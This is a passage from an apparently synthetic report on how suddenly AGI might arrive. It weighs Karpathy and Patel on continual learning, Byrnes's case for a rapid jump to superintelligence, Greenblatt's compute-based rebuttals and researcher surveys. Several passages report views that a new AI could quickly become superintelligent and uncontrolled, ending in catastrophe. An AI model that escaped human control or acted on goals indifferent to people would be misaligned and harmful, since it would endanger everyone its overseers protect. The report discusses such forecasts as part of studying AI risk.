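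This is evidence that a highly capable tool doesn't always quickly replace the people using it. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition could also work out what customers need and test the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI alone won't remove the obstacles in the first and last layers. They are most convincing about accountability, because a customer or a court may want a person to be responsible for the software no matter who wrote it.

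### If the missing idea comes late

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, though they don't claim that AI will stop improving then. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could sensibly have prepared for factories but not for computers. They don't say how many years ahead their forecast reaches. The AI Futures Project guessed from the comparison that they might have 50 to 100 years in mind, while Narayanan has since said that people will have reorganized work around AI within a couple of decades.

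For most scaling skeptics, the years after that matter most. If researchers find the missing idea in 2050, the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may be largely over. Workers will be used to handing tasks to AI, software will give it access to records and machines, and laws will assign responsibility for its mistakes. A new and much more capable kind of AI could fit into those arrangements, just as a better motor was easy to install in a factory that already ran on electricity.

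Regulators could still slow adoption by demanding new tests, and users would need time to learn where the new system fails. But Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that companies can now release a new ability to all their users at once, which leaves reorganization as the main delay. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more of that reorganization will already have happened.

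## Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel: the missing ability to learn on the job

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow spread of AI to slow institutions. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote the invented debate about scaling, calls such explanations "cope." He argues that companies hire people all the time and would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI workers if the models were as capable as people. He thinks the models fall short mainly because they don't get better at a job by doing it. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning, meaning that a system keeps improving from experience after its developers finish training it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, includes the same gap in a longer list of shortcomings.

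### Six months in a job

Suppose a podcaster hires a video editor. After six months she knows which clips the audience likes and what her boss always cuts, mostly because she noticed small things and adjusted. A language model may start with more knowledge than she did, but when a session ends it loses whatever it learned. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools for his own podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at chores such as tidying transcripts. After four paragraphs of correction, a model would begin to write the way he wanted, but he had to start again in the next session.

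Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by mail. A student tries once and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and a different student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Models already rely on notes of this kind. Claude Code summarizes long sessions, and Patel found that it would then undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. The models that Artificial Analysis tested on a simulated humanoid also kept only notes and code between practice runs, which was enough to play a toy piano but not to load a dishwasher.

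In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the two men discussed why this is hard to fix. A model holds information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in the working memory of the current session. Patel compared the two using Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight:

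weights: 70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

current session: about 320 kilobytes per token

A model uses about 35 million times as much storage for each token in the current session as its weights use for each token of training data. Karpathy compared the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of a book you read a year ago. He thinks people move the useful part of each day from working memory into long-term memory while they sleep, and models have no such stage. He suggested giving each user a small set of extra weights that could change overnight.

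Today's training methods don't teach models well on the job. In reinforcement learning, a model might attempt a mathematics problem 100 times and get it right three times. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including the mistakes. A job provides even less feedback, perhaps one judgment after a week's work. A model could instead write reflections on its day and train on them, but Karpathy says these reflections are too much alike, just as ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes. Too much training on such similar text makes the model worse.

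According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about the gap, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more hopeful that the problem will be solved soon.

### Karpathy's decade

In the October interview, Karpathy responded to predictions that 2025 would be the year of AI agents by saying that this would be the decade of agents. He wanted an agent that could replace an employee or an intern, and he thought it would take about ten years to fix everything that prevented this, including agents' weak computer skills and lack of continual learning. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of experience with predictions and said "it just feels like a decade to me."

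Karpathy is a mild skeptic. He expects AI in 2035 to still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way, after perhaps three to five more major changes to the algorithms. He once rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Adding 33 years of better algorithms halved its errors, but reducing them further took more data and computation. He concluded that everything improves together and no single factor dominates. If he is right, no single idea is likely to cause a jump. But he also said that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in the field and expected more, which is harder to reconcile with steady improvement.

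Karpathy's best-known argument comes from his work at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached its first nine, and each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9 percent, takes about as much work again. He calls this a march of nines, and said that his team got through two or three of them in about five years.

The march looks different to someone who wants to hand over a long job. Suppose that one mistake ruins the job and that mistakes are independent:

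| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, one more nine of reliability per step raises the chance of finishing the 100-step job from almost zero to better than one in three, and the next raises it to about nine in ten. Karpathy uses the nines to explain why progress is slow, but steady work on reliability can produce a fairly sudden change in what people can delegate.

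Karpathy also expects AI to leave economic growth at about 2 percent a year. He looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and couldn't find it, because each spread so slowly that its effect blended into the existing trend. He thinks engineers have been using software to build better software for decades, and that AI continues this.

Patel disagreed. He thinks AGI would amount to billions of extra workers, and he pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades. He had growth of around 20 percent in mind. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. At 20 percent it doubles in just under four years, about the pace that Christiano's definition requires for a slow takeoff. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a "discrete jump" without precedent. Patel cited the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose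 from 0.2 to 2 percent a year without any single crucial invention. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before that period but said he didn't have strong opinions.

Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Such a system would probably raise growth above 2 percent unless it were very expensive to run. Karpathy answered that nobody will suddenly have one, because AI will do some things and fail at others while society gradually adopts it. His growth forecast therefore assumes that AGI will arrive gradually, so it can't be evidence for a gradual arrival.

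### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about programming agents within months. In October 2025 he had found them little help with an unusual program he was writing, and called their work "slop." By early 2026 he was programming mostly in English. The Decoder reports that he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a later interview, which Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said things had "changed fundamentally" as of that month.

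In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment unsupervised on a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up the main stage of its own training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

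None of this gives a new date for AGI, and Karpathy may still expect a decade of work. But one of his reasons for expecting slow progress has weakened. In October he agreed with Patel that agents' trouble with original code was relevant to whether AI would soon speed up AI research, and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer." Five months later an agent was doing such research for him. It cut training time by a modest 11 percent. Halving the time would take six such cuts in a row, and later ones would probably be harder to find.

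His change of mind also counts against his confidence that there will be no jumps. He used these tools daily and knew the field as well as almost anyone, yet he didn't foresee a change that, by his own account, was fundamental and happened about two months later.

### Patel's two essays

Patel published his first essay on continual learning on June 2, 2025, and his second on December 2. In June he wrote that solving the problem would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models," because copies of a model can pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies each spend six months as consultants, together they gain 500 years of experience, and every copy can then have all of it. With other copies in other professions, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

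In the same essay, Patel expected plenty of warning, even though his forecast sounds like one of sudden arrival. He thought companies would rush out a broken early version of continual learning long before anyone had one that learned like a person. He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn a white-collar job as well as a person does. In the October interview, he told Karpathy that he expected much faster growth without a single moment of invention.

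In June, Patel had written mostly about what would happen once continual learning was solved, but in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote more about how researchers would solve it. He predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He no longer expected runaway gains for whoever reached that level first. His expected date had hardly moved, and he didn't describe the essay as a change of mind.

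Patel's main reason was the precedent of GPT-3, which showed in 2020 that a model could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions. This was a striking new ability, but researchers were still improving it five years later. He expects continual learning to develop in the same way.

He also expects rivals to quickly work out how any early version operates and copy it. As in LeCun's argument, copying would limit any one company's lead without slowing the field. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as having more users, had not given any company a lasting lead.

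In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the December essay, Patel also suspects that pooled learning would have diminishing returns, with the first 1,000 AI consultants learning a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth almost nothing new. If every tenfold increase in copies halved what the AI still had to learn about consulting, 1,000 copies would leave an eighth of it unlearned and a million would leave a sixty-fourth. The other 999,000 copies would add only about 11 percentage points. But the owner could instead put 1,000 copies into each of 1,000 professions, leaving only an eighth of each unlearned. Diminishing returns within a profession therefore do little to weaken Patel's June argument, which was about an AI learning every profession.

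He also still holds to the explosive part of his forecast. In December he still expected AGI within a decade or two, in the form of billions of humanlike minds that can copy and merge what they know.

### Whole or by degrees

Karpathy and Patel agree on what is missing, so their diagnosis can't tell us how suddenly AGI will arrive. Imagine that researchers discover in 2032 how to make a model learn as efficiently as a person. In a comment on Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while companies would soon be using 10^27 to train one model:

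10^27 / (3 × 10^23) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

On these figures, the first such model could gain thousands of lifetimes of learning almost immediately and would far surpass any person. Greenblatt inferred that early versions must learn less efficiently than people or need more computing power for each thing they learn. This guess is reasonable, but it rests partly on how extreme the alternative would be.

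The ability could instead come by degrees. A model might first remember a client's preferences for a week, then update its weights every month, then every night, with each version going on sale. People would see AGI coming, but perhaps only a short time ahead. Another commenter, who had worked on *AI 2027*, pointed out that the scenario describes much the same sequence. Its companies retrain their models on recent work every week and later every day, before finding something better in mid-2027. The steps take only months because AI is by then doing much of the research.

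Patel finds that story very implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how learning works, when people have been trying for most of a century. But a long record of human failure is a poor reason to think that today's kind of model can't solve a problem. People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, until Alpöge and Claude did it in November 2026. Patel could fairly answer that a computer can check a proof in hours, while it may take months to find out whether an AI has learned a job. He also notes that AI companies pay for special training in skills such as using Excel, which would be pointless if they expected to have a humanlike learner soon. This point is weakened by the fact that a company may want to sell a spreadsheet assistant this year whatever it expects next year.

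### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of how well AI does whole pieces of paid work. It contains 240 projects, nearly all from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Many submissions were incomplete or corrupted, and some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

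| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where the next-best model scored 21.3 percent. Better models explain only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the July tests added a second agent, which opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for its competitors.

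These results are hard to reconcile with Patel's remark in December 2025 that models were becoming more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. They also make Karpathy's ten-year estimate look long. The odds of passing rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold increase in 13 months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the best agent would pass 90 percent of projects in about ten months and 99 percent about nine months later. Adding a nine of reliability every nine months would be much faster than Tesla managed. But this projection relies on only two data points, the test conditions changed between them, and the remaining projects may well be the hardest.

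The scores also show that passing through intermediate steps does little to rule out sudden progress. Anyone could watch the index rise through 4 and 16 percent, yet the whole climb fits within the two years that count as sudden. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that newer agents were steadily producing better work than older ones, even though nearly all of it still failed. As with the nines, the pass rate didn't show this improvement until the work became good enough to accept.

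However, the index hardly tests continual learning. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and each brief contains everything the agent needs, so an agent that forgets each project when it finishes would score just as well as one that remembers. The agent can learn from the checking agent's criticism during a project, but it doesn't carry those lessons into the next one. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent therefore shows that AI can do much more paid work without continual learning than it could a year earlier, but not that it could replace the video editor once she has six months of experience in the job.

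The evidence on longer and messier work is less impressive. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found in July that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, though he was speaking before the latest jump in the index. One of Patel's bets from June 2025 would be a better test. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding missing receipts and emailing people until they send their invoices.

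## Steven Byrnes: language models will fail and the replacement will arrive suddenly

Patel expects companies to sell a clumsy version of on-the-job learning years before anyone builds a good one, but Steven Byrnes thinks the clumsy versions will be of little use. Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, where he studies how the brain produces human motives. He doubts language models at least as strongly as LeCun does, and thinks they will never become superintelligent, however developers train them further and whatever software they build around them. But *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, argues that the AI that replaces them will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years. "Foom" is slang for a jump of this kind. Byrnes expects the jump to end badly, because nobody yet knows how to make such an AI care about people.

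### One brain design, many skills

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes believes that they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and reason from experience. Nobody knows how it works, but the instructions for building it have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Humans later used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the African savannah.

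Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that AI researchers haven't found. He thinks AI built on that core could take up new kinds of work without being adapted to each one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do that adapting, and many believers in scaling expect AI to do it. The world's eight billion human brains share roughly one design, and a person can take up industrial design without an engineer modifying their brain first. Similarly, a person operating an unfamiliar robot remotely can get much better at it within a few hours.

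### What language models learn by imitation

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability by imitating text. If people in the training data tend to follow X with Y, the model learns to produce Y after X. People don't learn this way. Someone who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" rather than repeating it. Imitation makes a model useful very quickly, but Byrnes thinks it takes the model only about as far as existing human knowledge.

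His example of the alternative is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together. A language model that had never seen grammatical sentences wouldn't start writing them.

Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. In an interview in February 2026, Byrnes argued that this adds less than it seems to. He cited research on models that had this extra training. When such a model solved a problem on its first try, the original model could usually solve it too if it had a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information:

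log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

Byrnes estimated that imitation supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, since a model with random weights would essentially never write a correct answer. He acknowledged that researchers outside the big companies may not know the best current methods. He returned to the subject later that year in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. One reader concluded from it that a model learns something from every token it imitates, but needs vastly more tokens to learn anything new by trial and error.

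The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a problem for this view because no training text contained one. Byrnes could reply as he did about Olympiad mathematics, where he said that models succeed because there are only so many techniques and they have seen them all. But if combining known techniques was enough to prove the hypothesis, the limits of imitation are far above what most people can do.

### Why the first impressive version would come late

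AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Byrnes says that getting it to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. He expects brain-like AI to follow the same pattern. A system that learns from scratch can't repeat an expert's advice without understanding it, so it would have to learn language and a great deal about the world before it could do any office work.

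The replacement would also have to compete with language models, so investors and customers would mostly ignore it until it did something that language models can't. Byrnes thinks the hard research would be over by then. Developers could add more simulated neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

| What Byrnes estimates | His figure |
|---|---|
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
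| Time between them | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming GPU |
| When AGI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years after June 2025 |

Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes says *AI 2027* has the same stretch of development taking millions of person-years. At the low end of his range, a single training run would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. He expects its developers would still be testing it then, so no customer would have used an earlier version.

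His hardware estimate is the most surprising of these. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Byrnes thinks a human-level system will need a thousandth of that. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-center chip. Together these can do at most about 10^16 operations a second:

2 × 10^22 operations / 10^16 per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

Byrnes guesses that training would take a couple of weeks, so his figures are roughly consistent. But 2 × 10^22 is only about a fifteenth of Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and such estimates are very uncertain.

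Byrnes is not confident in his dates. He won't rule out 2030, because it took only five years to get from the first large language models to GPT-4, even though companies had to build huge data centers along the way. A method that ran on a few chips could develop faster. He also won't rule out 2050, because nobody can say how long it will take to find a missing insight.

### A jump without self-improvement

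In Bostrom's formula, AI improves quickly if researchers put in enormous effort or if each improvement is easy. *AI 2027* attributes its jump to increased effort, as AI systems do more and more of the research, while Byrnes attributes his to easy improvements. As the earlier table showed, easier improvements can speed up progress as much as extra effort does.

Byrnes thinks any AI good enough to do excellent AI research will already be good at everything else, because the same general ability to figure things out produces both. Recursive self-improvement would then shorten the last part of a jump in ability that was already happening. He disagrees on this point with Yudkowsky, who has put more weight on AI redesigning itself.

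Several of the gradualists' arguments therefore don't count against Byrnes's view. Marcus replied to Anthropic that a faster coding tool isn't self-improvement, and Chollet argued that a single AI couldn't build something smarter than itself. Byrnes could accept both claims and still expect superintelligence within two years of the first impressive results. He would have to answer Chollet's point about friction, though, because it applies to human researchers too.

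### Why nobody has found it yet

Companies spend so much money on AI that one might expect somebody to have found such a powerful method already, if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years earlier, but he cites Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases, and arguably nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. None of them is a close match for AI; nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, for example.

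He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote, might turn out to have a proof that is elegant in hindsight. Alpöge and Claude's proof is enormously long, which isn't what he had in mind, but computer-checked proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones, and someone may yet find a short one.

His better evidence is the brain. If the cortex runs a learning algorithm that nobody understands, then an undiscovered algorithm exists, even if that seemed unlikely beforehand.

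A second objection is that language models will discover the new method themselves as they steadily automate research. Byrnes expected them to help about as much as Google or a good programming library. That estimate was already low in June 2025, and it looks much too low now that Karpathy's agent has independently found ways to speed up training. But Byrnes also said he wasn't sure it mattered, because a new method found by language models could still lead to the jump he describes. That reply is sound, but the jump would surprise the world less, because people would already have watched AI take over a large part of research.

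### Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, who defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output, argues that an AI able to transform the world will follow a slightly worse one that has already had large effects. The builders of the worse one will have a strong incentive to sell it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that there is always a precursor but denied that it must have a large effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, the pile of uranium was close to doing so but produced essentially no power. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

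A gradualist can answer that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to profit from every model they train. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change that opened up a huge range of new skills at once, so such changes must be possible. They are, but AI researchers may not find one before less dramatic improvements have changed the economy.

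Byrnes considers a version of Christiano's argument against his own view. Developers could use AI's speed, copying and size before it reaches human level, to make up for its other weaknesses. Those advantages would then already be in use when AI reached human level, so they wouldn't carry it quickly past that point. Byrnes replies that this would require a specific obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

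In a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says he thinks the first version of a new method will be wasteful, needing perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match top experts, and that making it efficient would take time. He expects somebody to train a weaker system on a huge cluster and use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the weaker version with a language model, which would make the change even smoother.

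He also disputed the AlphaZero comparison. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and some got fairly close to the best players partly by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, did go from about the thousandth-best human player to slightly better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But Greenblatt calculated that computation matters a lot even there. He measured skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely players differ. A skilled player is perhaps 2 above the median, and a strongly superhuman program perhaps 7.5. If every tenfold increase in computation adds *g* standard deviations, the climb takes:

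extra computation = 10^(5.5/*g*)

Greenblatt estimated *g* at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero. The middle value, 3, gives about 70 times as much computation. He expects *g* to be only about 1.2 for AI in general when it reaches the level of top people, which gives about 38,000 times as much.

Whether that would slow anyone down depends on the starting point. The table shows how many operations it would take to train a strongly superhuman system from each man's starting point. According to Greenblatt, companies would soon be using about 10^27 operations to train one model.

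| Operations to train the first skilled system | If *g* = 3 | If *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 (Byrnes) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 (a thousand human lifetimes) | 2 × 10^28 | 10^31 |

Existing data centers could finish the job from Byrnes's starting point, even at the slower rate. From Greenblatt's, they couldn't at either rate until the algorithms improved or companies built many more chips. So most of their disagreement about takeoff is about how inefficient the first working version will be. Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because engineers usually get something to work before they make it efficient. Byrnes thinks researchers will do most of the efficiency work early, while the method still looks irrelevant, since nobody wants to wait a year for a training run they could shorten to weeks.

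Byrnes rejected the idea of combining the new method with imitation. He thought a brain module that made a person repeat whatever she heard in similar situations would hinder her learning. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies language models will already do a substantial share of human work when the new method overtakes the best people, over a year or two and with vast computing resources. That would still be sudden, but very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world.

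### How far apart they are

Greenblatt expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He considers this slow, but anything up to two years is sudden by this report's definition, so the critic's range partly overlaps with Byrnes's view. He gave only a 3 percent chance to the extreme case, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. He put the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent before extreme superintelligence. He thought people in AI safety tended to underrate this possibility.

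He also said that his expectations about takeoff don't depend much on language models succeeding. He put the chance that they would be the main route to AGI at about 65 percent, assuming AGI arrives before 2035. His case for a slower takeoff relies more on the way technologies usually improve, with bad versions before good ones, and on his belief that AGI will at first need a great deal of computing power.

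Greenblatt counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, because people who expect one had predicted that early systems would attract a lot of money. He thought this evidence favored a slower takeoff by about two to one, enough to lower a 50 percent estimate of a sudden takeoff to 33 percent, or a 90 percent estimate to 82. Byrnes has a reason to discount even that update, since nearly all the money has gone into a method he thinks will fail.

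### Whether the new method would need years of refinement

After Greenblatt's comment, Byrnes looked into how language models had become more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) had tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Drawing on their work, Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the transformer was a very important step, but that researchers had since made the core learning algorithm only about ten times more efficient, or roughly 30 percent a year since 2018.

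He checked this against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73. Byrnes suggested this breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes takes this as some support for a sudden takeoff. If researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after discovering it, progress won't be spread over a long series of improvements. The new method he expects would also depend less on data, which removes another source of gradual gains. He calls the evidence weak and had never trained a language model himself.

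The same numbers could support Greenblatt. If the first version of the new method were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, improving it by 30 percent a year would take about 26 years. Slow refinement is evidence for a jump only if the first version needs little refinement. Byrnes is guessing that it will need little, and we can't tell from the history of language models whether he is right.

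### From one brain to a short research path

Byrnes's argument is weakest where it infers the few person-years of research from the brain's existence. The brain shows that a compact learning algorithm exists, but not how long people will take to find one or how much of that time will come after the first impressive result. A twelve-character password is also short, but guessing it could take centuries. Byrnes relies on the same point, that something simple can be hard to find, when he explains why nobody has found the algorithm. But his argument also requires nearly all the difficulty to come before the first impressive result, and simplicity alone doesn't establish that. Greenblatt observed that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing such a model took many years of research.

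Another commenter made the objection more specific, arguing that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate improvements. There might be twenty, which would easily fit in the genome. Suppose ten were still missing when an AI first impressed people, and each took a team six months to find. Finding them all would take five years, and the public would see better AI every six months. A third commenter replied that researchers needn't add the parts in the order evolution did. If you copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, it might not run until you fitted the last piece.

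Byrnes answers that an AI without the important parts wouldn't be impressive. This is hard to refute, partly because he counts a new method as relevant only when it can do things that language models can't. As language models improve, that threshold rises and moves closer to superintelligence, which makes the short final stretch more believable but less dramatic. In June 2025 an AI could have passed the threshold with fairly ordinary intellectual work, but by December 2026 it would have to compete with systems that do research-level mathematics.

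Byrnes could also be wrong about the neuroscience. One reader who had built models of deeper brain structures thought the cortex worked much like a transformer. On that view, language models already have a rough equivalent of the cortex and lack only the parts beneath it, which researchers could add. AGI could still arrive suddenly if those parts were few and simple, because connecting them to today's models could produce a jump in capability.

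Byrnes's reasoning is also difficult to check in full, because he withholds some of it to avoid helping anyone build this kind of AI before people know how to make it safe. That is a responsible choice if he is right, but readers have too little evidence to judge an estimate as precise as "0 to 30 person-years."

### What he said in 2026

By the February 2026 interview, coding agents had become very useful, and Byrnes admitted he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do. He had also stopped saying they would plateau, pointing out that chess programs keep getting better at chess. He now says language models will keep improving in some ways but never match people in others.

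To illustrate the difference, he imagined sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy. He doubts that the models would do the same, because they keep new ideas in the working memory of a session and can't build on them indefinitely. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March), he considered a system that keeps collecting data and retraining a model on it. He wrote that if this worked, the learning would come from the retraining, not from imitation. He expects a model that trains on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse.

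Nobody can run the sealed-world experiment, but Byrnes also made a guess that is easier to test: a language model with a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practice would do badly unless it had trial-and-error training. Artificial Analysis's humanoid test was fairly similar, though it allowed much less practice. The models did well at some tasks and badly at others. Their successes, and Astra's at ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, are evidence against the idea that language models can only do what they already know. But they provide little evidence about the months of accumulated learning that Byrnes thinks matter most.

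None of this changed his forecast of a sudden takeoff, in which the new kind of AI would go from almost unknown to superintelligent within a year or two. Asked about unemployment, he said he expected catastrophe or utopia before widespread job losses. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he attributed the slow refinement of language models mostly to their dependence on data and computing power, a dependence he said brain-like AI wouldn't share.

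### Whether Byrnes stands alone

Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky firmly expects a jump. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he expected economic growth to continue at about its usual rate until AI suddenly ended the world. He is less clearly a skeptic of scaling language models. He called GPT-3 broad but shallow, and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but he allowed that systems built from giant transformers might improve somewhat more smoothly than brains did. A reader of Byrnes's essay noted that Yudkowsky's later letter in *TIME* seemed to treat scaling language models as dangerous in itself.

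Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, is a closer match. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, and that the models would become only useful tools. He thought someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would be dead within a year after. He guessed that the remaining insights were few and would take 5 to 15 years to find. He left open where they might come from, mentioning both a small change to language models and the kind of neurosymbolic system that Marcus wants.

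Byrnes's predictions about language models have been poor. He expected GPT-6 to bring subtle improvements and meaningless gains on benchmarks. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, which he thought unlikely, the rest of his forecast might no longer hold. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close enough to that exception that nobody should rely on the forecast without revising it, even though one proof doesn't mean AI has solved mathematics.

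Like Byrnes, Ruthenis deeply doubts language models and expects a sudden arrival. But nearly all of his essay is about why language models will fall short. He covers the jump in a single sentence and doesn't argue for why it would take less than a year. Byrnes's essay mostly explains why the replacement for language models would arrive so fast, and he declines to argue there that language models will fail.

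## How common the combination is among AI researchers

Byrnes and Ruthenis both doubt language models and still expect AGI to arrive suddenly, but two examples don't show how common that combination is. LeCun, Marcus and the other critics are a poor sample too, since we know their opinions mainly because they write essays and give interviews. Surveys reach far more researchers. Some include a question about whether current methods are enough for AGI, and others include one about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, but none of the surveys below reports how answers to the two questions are related.

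### How many researchers doubt scaling

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about two-thirds from people at universities. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* put the figure at 76 percent but said the question was about large language models.

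"Current approaches" covers more than language models, including, for instance, programs that learn games by playing against themselves. Someone who distrusted language models but expected another current method to succeed could have answered that scaling would work, and so wouldn't have been counted as a scaling skeptic. The survey could also have overcounted skeptics, because someone who thinks scaling needs a few modest refinements could truthfully call scaling alone unlikely to work. We can't tell which error is larger.

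The 76 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, between 150 and 260 people answered. The random error would then be at most about 7 percentage points, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may hold stronger opinions than their colleagues.

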